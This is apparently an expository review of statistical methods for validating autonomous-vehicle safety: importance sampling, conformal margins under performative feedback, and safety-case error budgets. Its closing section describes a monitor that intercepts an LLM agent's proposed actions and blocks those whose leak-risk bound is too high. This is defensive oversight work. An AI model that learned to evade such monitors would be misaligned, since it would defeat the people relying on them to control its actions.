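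In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the noise in training and the number of factors in the weights. In their simulation, vehicles follow a model of natural driving almost all the time. Every tenth of a second, a criticality measure estimates whether any nearby vehicle could cause a crash within about a second. If so, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles drive naturally, so each contributes a factor of 1 to the weight.

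Training is called "dense" because it discards the noncritical moments and joins the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to do this with dense training but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward for the network. A run without a crash earns zero, and a crash earns a penalty that grows with its weight. This trains the network to produce likely crashes often enough that none of them has a large weight. But a network that learns only from its own runs can avoid the penalty by never producing the crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, its tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous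 manoeuvre a 1% probability at critical moments.

They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
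| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups in these tests are much larger because the team used a simplified traffic model, since even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The first three rows therefore better show what the method can do.

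Uneven weights limited how much the trained traffic reduced the number of tests. In the 400-metre test, crashes occurred in 0.32% of the runs with trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. If every crash had had the same weight, the number of tests would have fallen by the same factor. It fell by a factor of only 2,100, about a tenth of that.

The 2026 tests of Autoware use a similar design. Liu and colleagues calculate how critical each manoeuvre is by multiplying its natural probability by the chance that it leads to a crash. They compute that chance with a model of human driving in place of the tested car. If the car drives very differently from a human, the tests concentrate on the wrong moments, so more tests are needed.

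The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, so plain simulation would produce a crash about every 330 miles. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for a car that crashes once in a million miles. The team also tuned the simulated drivers' error rates to match real crash frequencies, so the close match with Michigan's crash records is not an independent check of the agent model.

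The tests also found faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware stopped and stayed stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Failures that never appear in the sample

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single experiment can still be far too low. Suppose a car has two types of failure, and an engineer who knows about only the first builds a proposal around it:

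| | Natural probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known type | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |
| Unknown type | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 |

The true failure probability is 10 in a million. The unknown type of failure has a 99% chance of never occurring in 10,000 weighted runs. The engineer then sees about 1,000 failures and estimates p at one in a million, with an apparent error of only 3%. In the remaining 1% of experiments, a single failure of the unknown type raises the estimate to about 900 in a million. The estimates average to the correct value, but an engineer who runs the experiment once will almost certainly conclude that the car is ten times safer than it is.

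In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that tests designed around a stand-in for the tested car may underestimate its crash rate if the car is unsafe in states where the stand-in is safe, because the tests rarely visit those states. Their method combines several stand-ins and adjusts the share of each as results come in. This helps as long as at least one stand-in has the same weakness as the car.

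The 2025 method of Yang and colleagues also draws a fixed share of tests from natural traffic, so every possible failure will eventually appear. But if that share is 10%, a failure that has a natural probability of one in a million and that the other tests never produce will appear only about once in 10 million tests.

Subset simulation can miss failures in the same way. If a car's camera can't recognise one rare kind of trailer, and none of the first 1,000 encounters involves one, the method generates all later batches by making small random changes to close encounters with other vehicles. The fault will appear only if one of those changes replaces a vehicle with the trailer.

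The most direct way to check a weighted estimate is to compare it with plain simulation. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain tests and found that the frequencies of different crash types agreed with their weighted results. But this comparison can't reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so perception failures could not occur in any run.

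### An upper bound from weighted runs

The exact binomial bound counts every failure equally, so it doesn't apply to weighted runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound for weighted runs. They begin with a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe and use a more accurate simulator to bound the probability of failure from that set.

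The engineer draws a share α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the natural distribution. Every possible run then has at least 1−α times its natural probability, so no weight can exceed 1/(1−α). With equal shares, the limit is 2. These limits apply when the engineer chooses between the two distributions once per run, as Dietrich and colleagues do for the starting state. If the engineer chose again at each of 100 steps, the limit with equal shares would be 2¹⁰⁰.

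Let each failure count as its weight and each success as zero, and call the mean of these values m and their sample variance V. With confidence 1−δ, the bound for N runs is

p ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + [7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N−1))] × 1/(1−α)

The published theorem prints the last term inside the square root, but the proof places it outside, as here.

The square-root term shrinks when the proposal matches the failures well, because the weighted values then vary less. The last term doesn't depend on the results. For 10,000 runs, 95% confidence and equal shares, it is about 0.0017, whereas 10,000 plain runs without a failure give a total bound of 0.0003. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs, whereas 3 million plain runs without a failure would bring the whole bound that low.

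Weighting therefore improves this bound only when failures are common enough to occur many times in plain simulation. Dietrich and colleagues' first test is such a case. A car must brake to avoid the vehicle in front, and the set of supposedly safe starting states assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s². In the simulation it brakes at only 3 m/s² and fails with probability 0.00845. The following bounds use the two formulas at 95% confidence, with equal shares and a proposal that covers exactly the states that fail:

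| Runs | Typical bound, plain | Typical bound, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0264 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0104 |
| 100,000 | 0.00894 | 0.00869 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00860 | 0.00849 |

Even with this ideal proposal, weighting gives a tighter bound than plain simulation only somewhere above 10,000 runs. Beyond that, the weighted bound improves faster. In Dietrich and colleagues' experiment, its gap from the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, while the gap for plain simulation shrank in proportion to about 1/√N.

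In the second, harder test, a simulated drone had to be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres throughout. The learned failure region missed some failures, so only 15% of the runs came from it. After a million runs, with a one-in-a-million chance that the bound was wrong, the weighted method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, and plain simulation gave 0.0143. The true probability was about 0.0137, so the gain was small in absolute terms.

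The last term is large because the formula allows for failures outside the region where the engineer expects them. In the example with two types of failure, this bound includes the unknown type, which the usual error estimate of 3% leaves out. If the engineer could prove that every failure lies in the expected region, all the weights would be small and the last term could shrink.

Without such a proof, importance sampling can't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out failures in unknown situations. Sampling some situations more often means sampling others less, and an unknown failure may occur in one of those. An engineer can still use weighted runs to estimate the probability of known types of failure and separate plain runs to bound the probability of the rest. If 3 million plain runs contain no failure of any other type, the probability of all other types together is at most one in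 a million, with 95% confidence.

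## Does a guarantee survive when the other agents adapt to the verified system?

A safety bound computed in simulation no longer applies once an engineer uses the result to improve the car's driving policy, because pedestrians respond to the new policy. Methods published since 2025 can keep a guarantee valid after such a change, provided the engineer can limit how strongly pedestrians react.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

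These methods build on conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to draw a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a program predicts the path of each pedestrian who crosses a road. An engineer records 19 crossings and notes the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. The four largest of these distances are 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6 metres. For a 90% region, the engineer takes the 18th smallest, which is 1.0 metre.

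If the next crossing is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds 1.0 metre only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. With N recorded crossings and an allowed miss rate of α, the rule takes the error ranked

(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This argument doesn't depend on how people walk or how good the predictor is. A poor predictor gives a wide region, but the region is still valid. The amount of data limits the coverage the engineer can claim. A 99% region would require the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the engineer needs at least 99 crossings.

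A planner can use the region as a safety margin. If the car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian, it plans to stay 1.8 metres from every predicted position. As long as the pedestrian stays within 1 metre of the prediction, the gap between them is at least 0.8 metres. The error is the largest one during the crossing, so the 90% applies to the whole crossing, not to each moment.

The 90% is also an average over all the datasets the engineer might have collected. With only 19 crossings, about one dataset in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 77% of future crossings. Methods that give a firmer guarantee use a slightly larger margin and have a confidence level 1−δ, as with the bounds on failure probability.

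The ranking argument requires the old and new crossings to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent crossings from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but crossings recorded around one car are generally not exchangeable with crossings around a car that drives differently.

### The margin changes the pedestrian

In an invented example, the engineer collects the data with a car that keeps a 2-metre margin. In that data, 90% of pedestrians stay within 1 metre of their predicted paths, so the engineer reduces the margin to 1 metre. The car now passes closer, and pedestrians step further aside than the program predicts. Suppose each metre taken off the margin adds 20 centimetres to the distance from the predicted path that covers 90% of pedestrians. That distance is now 1.2 metres, so the 1-metre margin is too small.

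The engineer can measure again and set the margin to 1.2 metres. The wider margin makes people a little calmer, so the next measurement is 1.16 metres, and the margin soon settles near 1.17. If people reacted six times as strongly, so that each metre taken off the margin added 1.2 metres to the error, the margin would swing more and more widely, from 2 metres to 1, 2.2, 0.76 and 2.49.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers down another road. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. In the example, 1.17 metres is the stable margin.

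They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. In the margin example, the corresponding factor is 0.2 with the mild reaction and 1.2 with the strong one.

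A stable model may not exist. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Stability also doesn't ensure a good outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss. A car's stable margin fits the behaviour it produces, but a different margin might let everyone cross sooner.

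### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply this theory to motion planning. They call the change in the data an endogenous distribution shift because the system's own controller causes it. In each round of their method, the system drives with the current margin, records new trajectories and uses conformal prediction to compute a new margin. The new margin is mixed with the previous one to avoid sudden jumps, and the rounds stop when the margin changes by less than a threshold.

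The convergence proof needs two limits. L_CP is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the trajectories, and L_MPC is the most the trajectories can change per unit of change in the margin. If

L_MPC × L_CP < 1

then each round brings the distribution of trajectories closer to a unique stable one. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. The condition therefore depends mainly on L_MPC, which combines the planner's response to a new margin with the other agents' response to the planner.

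In their simulations, vehicles start on a circle, usually near opposite sides, and try to reach their goals within 30 seconds. With two vehicles, only the tested one uses a margin, but both plan to avoid each other. With three, all of them use margins. The single calibration had 1,000 trajectories, while the repeated method had 250 in each of four rounds:

| Test | Margin | Predictions missed | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
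|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

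With two vehicles, the single calibration's margin was far too wide, and the tested vehicle made long detours or got stuck. With three, the margin was too narrow, and prediction errors exceeded it four times as often as allowed. An engineer therefore can't assume that an old calibration is already cautious, or repair it by always widening the margin.

Recalibration brought the miss rate close to the target in both tests, though 11.0% is slightly above the 10% allowed. The margins also hold separately for each of the ten steps the planner looks ahead, so more than 10% of runs can have a miss in at least one step.

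The safety guarantee applies only once the distribution has settled. In the simulated two-vehicle test without retraining, the collision rate over the four rounds was 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. On a road, the 6.5% in the second round would have been real collisions. The margin in that round was too narrow because the engineers had measured it while the vehicle was driving with a much wider one, the same error as cutting the margin from 2 metres to 1 in the invented example.

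The three-vehicle test also raises doubts about convergence. The method met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let the version without retraining continue, the margins began to swing back and forth again, most strongly when they smoothed the updates only slightly. They conclude that the stable point is itself unstable, meaning that small disturbances push the process away from it. Apart from noise in the data, a process that meets the contraction condition cannot drift away like this, so this test probably violates the condition.

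A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the margin has settled. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that exact convergence takes infinitely many rounds even when every assumption holds, so engineers have to stop once the change falls below a threshold. Running several more rounds after that and repeating the process from a different starting margin would be safer, though neither proves that the margin will stay the same.

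### Allowing for the reaction in advance

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for every round, including the early ones. They widen the margin to allow for the largest change in people's behaviour that the next policy could cause.

Let r be the old margin, q the error quantile measured while the car used it, and r′ the new margin. Two limits connect a change in the margin to a change in the pedestrian's path:

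- Changing the margin by 1 metre changes the car's planned controls by at most L_U.
- Changing the controls by one unit moves the pedestrian by at most β metres at any time, if all chance events stay the same.

Together, these mean that the prediction error can grow by at most κ × |r′ − r|, where κ = β × L_U. The new margin must cover the measured error plus this growth:

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

The new margin appears on both sides, because the allowance depends on how far the margin moves. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

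r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) when q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) when q > r

With κ = 0.2, an old margin of 2 metres and a measured quantile of 1 metre, the new margin is (1 + 0.4)/1.2, or 1.17 metres. The margin falls by 0.83 metres, so the error can grow by at most 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17 metres, to 1.17 metres, which the new margin still covers. In the invented example, where people react exactly as strongly as this limit allows, one update reaches the stable margin without going below it. If people react less strongly, the next measured quantile will be below 1.17 metres and the margin can shrink again.

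If the measured quantile is larger than the old margin, the update sets the new margin above the quantile, because increasing the margin may itself make the other agents react. For example, an old margin of 2 metres and a quantile of 2.2 metres give a new margin of 2.25 metres.

The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1−δ over the data from the current round, the next policy will violate the safety specification with probability at most α, as long as the planner can find a plan that respects the new margin. The engineer has this guarantee before the new policy drives. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) draws the same contrast with Binny and Dixit's method, which has a proof of convergence but no proof of coverage after each update.

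The update is safe for any correct κ below 1, but the proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the margin's distance from its stable value by at most 2κ/(1−κ). This factor is 0.5 at κ = 0.2, so the distance at least halves each round, and it reaches 1 at κ = 1/3. Sampling error also matters more as κ approaches 1/3. If the measured quantile is always within 1 centimetre of the true one, the margin ends up within 2.5 centimetres of its stable value at κ = 0.2, but only within 10 centimetres at κ = 0.3.

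*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), by the same group, extends the update to safety filters. In one of its examples, a safety margin causes the violation it is meant to prevent, even with no other agent present. The model has the effect of a control backwards, so a command that should move the system away from a boundary moves it towards the boundary. The engineer collects data with a constant command in the harmless direction, and every run is safe. The filter then uses the measured error as its margin. Near the boundary it issues a strong command in the other direction, which drives the system across, and a larger margin only makes that command stronger.

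### What the two simulations show

In the first test, a car crosses a pedestrian's path over five seconds and must stay at least 0.8 metres away. The predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks straight ahead at 0.5 m/s, but the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car at up to 1 m/s, faster when the car is closer. Each round has 1,000 runs, and the pedestrian may leave the predicted region in at most 10% of them.

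The robust update started from a deliberately wide margin, settled at about 0.78 metres, and met the target in every round. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra allowance, the share of pedestrians inside the region dropped to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin stopped changing. Two rules that kept their first calibration ended with margins of about 0.54 metres. The car took a more efficient route under these rules, but the share of pedestrians inside the region also fell to almost zero.

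The collapse is so complete partly because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. The random part of their motion adds up to only about 11 centimetres in each direction over the five seconds, so a margin that is slightly too small fails for almost all of them. Real people vary much more, so a similar error would probably fail for only some of them. The test also uses a favourable reaction, since the pedestrian always moves away from the car. A pedestrian who steps out because the car has slowed down would be more dangerous.

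In the second test, one quadcopter flies among five others, with 200 runs per round. The robust update reduced the margin from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. The rules that calibrated only once kept a margin of about 1.3 metres. Every method avoided all collisions, including the methods with no valid guarantee, so this test doesn't show that the extra allowance makes flight safer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the result to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions among similar drones and barely changed their behaviour when the margin changed.

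The drone test also used κ = 0.6, well outside the range in which convergence is proven. The factor 2κ/(1−κ) is then 3. The margin may have settled anyway because it was shrinking, and the proof gives a smaller factor for shrinking updates, 2κ/(1+κ), which is 0.75 here. This smaller factor would not help if a measurement ever exceeded the current margin.

Their method does not guarantee 90% coverage of all five drones at once. They compute a 90% margin for each drone and use the largest. This covers each drone in at least 90% of runs, but the misses may fall in different runs, so up to half of all runs could include a miss. In the experiment, coverage stayed above 90%. To guarantee 90% coverage of all five together, an engineer would calibrate on the largest error among them in each run. Cherenson and Panagou use this kind of score for teams of cooperating robots. They treat a whole mission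 as one data point, so the robots within it can depend on each other in any way.

### Can anyone know how strongly people react?

The guarantee depends on κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β, the pedestrian's part of κ, but it compounds small effects at every step, so its value grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives an upper bound of about 190 metres on how far a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian, even if the two always stay at least 0.8 metres apart. The pedestrian can walk only about 7.5 metres during the encounter.

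They suggest estimating the limits from data instead. The engineer tries a range of margins, records how the plans and paths change between them, and uses the steepest change as the estimate. Under some conditions this gives an upper bound with its own confidence level, and the chance that the bound is wrong adds to δ. In a simulator, the engineer can run the same pedestrian with the same random choices against both policies. On a street, nobody can repeat an encounter and change only the car's policy, so the engineer would have to compare groups of people and could easily miss a small group that reacts strongly.

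The method also assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. This is reasonable for someone who is already walking and edges aside, but it fails for someone at the kerb deciding whether to cross. Suppose 2% of pedestrians step out unexpectedly when the margin is 2 metres, but 15% do so at 1.17 metres, and each of them ends up 3 metres from the predicted path. The 90% quantile then jumps from 1 metre to 3, while κ = 0.2 allows for growth of only 17 centimetres. The certified coverage would still be 90%, but the true coverage would be at most 85%.

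An engineer could predict the decision separately and use one region for pedestrians who go and another for those who wait. The remaining errors within each group would change more smoothly. But the car would then need to identify which group a pedestrian belongs to, or plan for both.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does not need a limit on people's reactions. It starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much the new policy can raise the probability of any action. If people follow the same rule as before, the probability of a trajectory changes only through the car's own choices, whose probabilities the engineer knows exactly. If no trajectory becomes more than twice as likely, the failure probability at most doubles. The method uses data from the safe policy to choose how much change to allow.

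This works even for a pedestrian who suddenly decides to cross, because the limit applies to the car's actions and not the pedestrian's path. However, it needs a policy that chooses actions at random with known probabilities, because a planner that always brakes in some situation produces no data about what happens if it doesn't. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations and datasets, and only if the mix of situations stays the same.

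Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume that the first margin is safe, and propose choosing one wide enough for any policy the car might use. For drones in open space, 8 metres may be enough, but at a crossing, a margin that covers anyone who might step out can block the road, as worst-case limits can. The engineer would then have to start with very slow driving or a safety driver, and make a separate case that this first policy is safe.

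The last assumption is that each round supplies fresh, independent data from the current policy. Perdomo and colleagues state a related assumption, that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This fails when people learn a car's habits gradually. If the engineer collects data for two weeks after an update, but pedestrians take six months to discover that the car always yields, the measured quantile reflects only the start of their reaction. An increase in the number of such cars has a similar effect. Data from later rounds would show the change, but the guarantee could be wrong until then.

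### How much data does each update take?

Both of the 2025 methods were tested with allowed miss rates of 10% or 15%. Road safety needs far smaller numbers. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reach their confidence level by lowering the allowed miss rate to

α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of runs in the round. This must be above zero, so n has to exceed ln(1/δ)/(2α²). With 200 runs, as in the drone test, the correction lowers the allowed rate from 10% to 1.3%, and the margin is the third-largest of the 200 errors.

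Most of this cost comes from the correction and not from the problem itself. Cherenson and Panagou use an exact binomial rule, which needs only (1−α)^n ≤ δ. This is the same condition as for a failure-free test, so the 3/n rule applies again at 95% confidence:

| Allowed miss rate | Runs per update, original correction | Runs per update, exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
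| 1 in a million | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |

These are the smallest numbers that give any margin, and with them the margin under the exact rule is the largest error in the data. If one pedestrian in 3,000 runs into the road unexpectedly, the margin has to be several metres wide, and the car may have no way past an ordinary pedestrian at the kerb. Conformal margins therefore become more like worst-case limits as the allowed miss rate falls. At this point, a better predictor helps more than further data.

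The miss rate is only an upper limit on the failure probability, because a pedestrian can leave the region without being hit. Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test had a miss rate of about 12% but collisions in only 0.5% of runs. To claim the lower figure, the engineer has to bound collisions directly for each new policy.

The confidence level also applies to only one update at a time. The car–pedestrian test ran for 20 rounds with δ = 0.05. Over 20 rounds, the 5% chances of error could add up to 100%, so there is no guaranteed confidence that every round was correct. For 95% confidence in all 20, δ must be 0.0025 in each. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, this only doubles the runs the exact rule needs per round, from about 3,000 to about 6,000, or about 120,000 over 20 rounds.

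Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask how much data any method would need to give a guarantee at the stable point. They measure reaction with L, an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. This differs from κ, which concerns distances.

Strong reactions amplify measurement errors. Suppose the share of pedestrians who step out is a + Lθ, where a is the base rate, L is the strength of their reaction, and θ is the share the car expects. The expectation matches the actual share when θ = a/(1−L). With L = 0.5, base rates of 5% and 6% lead to stable shares of 10% and 12%. With L = 0.9, they lead to 50% and 60%, so an error of one percentage point in the base rate produces an error of ten points in the stable share. To compensate, the engineer has to measure the base rate ten times as precisely,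 which takes a hundred times as much data.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee, for every population that reacts this strongly, both the chosen coverage and a region that rules anything out. More data doesn't help, because some populations look almost identical in the data but settle into opposite behaviour. The engineer has to weaken the reaction instead, for instance by making the car's behaviour depend less on its predictions.

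A line fitted to the simulation results shows that bringing the miss rate to within two percentage points of a 10% target took about 200 samples with no reaction, 500 at L = 0.5 and 1,300 at L = 0.7. A more realistic experiment concerned loan applicants who change their details to suit a lender's model. Nobody has measured L for pedestrians around a self-driving car, so we don't know which side of the threshold they are on.

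They also prove that if a predictor is slightly away from the stable point, its coverage falls by at most L times its distance from that point. This loss is an absolute probability, so if the distance is 0.01 and L is 0.5, the miss rate may be up to 0.005 above the target. That is small compared with a target miss rate of 10%, but it is five times a target of 1 in 1,000.

### When the cause lies outside the loop

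Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the car, such as fog or heavy traffic. These changes are easier to handle, because changing the car's margin doesn't alter the fog or traffic. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) mentions several remedies, including giving more weight to calibration data that resemble current conditions and continually adjusting the threshold. Continual adjustment typically controls the average miss rate over a long period, so it gives no guarantee for the next crossing.

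In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) choose a car's margin using conditions the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model to generate prediction errors typical of each condition. During a drive, the car measures the current condition, generates artificial errors for it and computes a conformal margin from them. It then widens the margin to allow for differences between artificial and real errors. With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step takes less than half a second.

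They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, under ten conditions, five of which the diffusion model had not seen in training. The widened margins met the 90% target in all ten conditions, but a margin from a single fixed condition did not. With that margin, the car frequently violated safety when it planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step avoided many of these collisions even though the predictions still missed too often, so a lack of collisions is poor evidence that a margin is valid.

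Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by reactions to the car for future work, but these can be hard to distinguish from shifts with other causes. In their test, the observed condition was the average sideways speed of the obstacles. On a real road, drivers may move sideways because of the weather or the road layout, or to get away from the car. If they are avoiding the car, it would be adjusting its margin to a quantity that its own driving had changed, which would bring back the feedback loop.

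## How are separate bounds combined into a case for deployment?

Each method described so far bounds one kind of failure under its own assumptions. To decide whether a car can go into service, an engineer has to combine these bounds, usually in a safety case. This is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. These conditions, called the operating domain, might be city streets in daylight and dry weather, with speed limits up to 30 mph.

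Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS. Its engineers analysed hazards such as hitting mine equipment or causing an explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They used laboratory experiments and a simulator to test whether the drone could retrace its path and land safely after a failure. Another team, working on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it.

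A diagram like this shows which claims have no evidence. It doesn't give the overall probability of failure when every claim is slightly uncertain, so the engineer also needs an error budget.

### An error budget for one trip

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to bound the probability that a trip ends in a collision. Its engineers list four ways this could happen:

| Source of failure | Evidence | Limit per million trips |
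|---|---|---|
| Failure within the model: the car collides in simulated traffic | 3 million random simulated trips without a collision | 1 |
| Error of the model: real people act differently from simulated ones | 100 decisions per trip, with an error of at most one in a million in each | 100 |
| Conditions outside the domain: fog comes down and the car doesn't notice | Fog on 1 trip in 1,000, missed 1% of the time | 10 |
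| Failure of the fallback: the car notices the fog but has a collision while pulling over | Fog on 1 trip in 1,000, collision 0.5% of the time | 5 |
| Total | | 116 |

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The collision probability is therefore at most 116 in a million, or about 1 in 8,600. This holds no matter how the four sources are related. If some trips fail in two ways at once, the sum counts them twice, so the true probability is lower.

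The model's error accounts for 86% of the total. Running ten times as many simulated trips would only reduce the total from 116 to 115, while halving the model's error would reduce it to 66. Halving the error would take observations of real people around this car, which are much harder to get than simulated trips.

If the engineers could instead justify the stricter ratio limit of 1% per decision on the model's error, the first two rows would add up to 2.7 in a million. The overall total would be about 18 in a million, and unnoticed fog would become the largest term.

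Confidence in the total depends on confidence in five measured limits: the simulated collision rate, the model's error, the frequency of fog, and the failure rates of the fog detector and the fallback. If each has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To have 95% confidence in the total, the engineers need 99% in each, which takes about 4.6/ε failure-free trials instead of 3/ε.

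The union bound covers only the failures on the list. If the engineers leave out brake failure, the sum will be too low, and they won't be able to detect the error from the arithmetic. The figures also depend on how other people respond. The fallback's 0.5% includes crashes in which another driver hits the back of the car as it slows down in fog, and this figure could change if a software update makes the car stop more abruptly.

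### When safeguards fail together

The budget adds probabilities because any one of the failures is enough to cause a collision. If a collision requires two safeguards to fail at once, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates instead. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but only if they are independent. If nothing is known about their dependence, the limits are

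max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

where p and q are the separate failure rates. With both at 1%, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.01, so assuming independence can understate it by a factor of 100.

A shared cause can move the joint failure probability across much of this range. Suppose thick fog disables both a camera and a laser scanner on 0.5% of trips, and they otherwise fail independently. Each still fails on 1% of trips overall, but they fail together on about 0.5%, 50 times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates. The engineer can avoid assuming independence by testing both safeguards at once. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 trials without a joint failure would bound the joint probability at 0.0001.

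Multiplying is correct in the budget's fog rows because the 1% is the detector's failure rate in fog. An engineer who used a rate measured in clear weather would be assuming that fog doesn't affect the detector.

Two safeguards can also become dependent because other people adapt to the system. An engineer might rely on the car to brake gently and on the driver behind to keep a safe distance. But if drivers learn that the car usually brakes gently, they may follow it more closely, which would leave the second safeguard weakest on the rare occasion when the first fails.

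### Sound bounds for software agents

Software agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks using tools such as commands for reading files or sending email. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) treat unknown dependence as an optimisation problem. Their monitor intercepts each action an agent proposes, computes an upper bound on the probability that the action breaks a security policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

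In the main example, an agent has to remove confidential material from file A, combine the result with file B and send it to an outside supplier. There is a 90% chance that A is confidential and a 20% chance that B is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Confidential material leaks if B is confidential, or if A is confidential and the redaction fails.

If all three facts are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is confidential, which contributes the full 10%, and B is confidential only on other occasions, which adds its full 20%, for a total of 30%. If a company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that uses the worst case would stop this email, but one that assumes independence would let it through.

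To find the worst case automatically, the method treats the probability of each combination of true and false facts as an unknown. These probabilities must add up to 1, agree with the known probability of each fact and be zero for impossible combinations. A linear program then finds the values that make a leak most likely. The result is exact, but the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so 40 facts produce about a trillion.

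The faster version tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. It is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Every probability distribution satisfies the program's constraints, but so do some sets of numbers that no distribution could produce. The computed maximum is therefore "sound", meaning that it can be too high but never too low. If it is too high, the monitor may block a harmless action.

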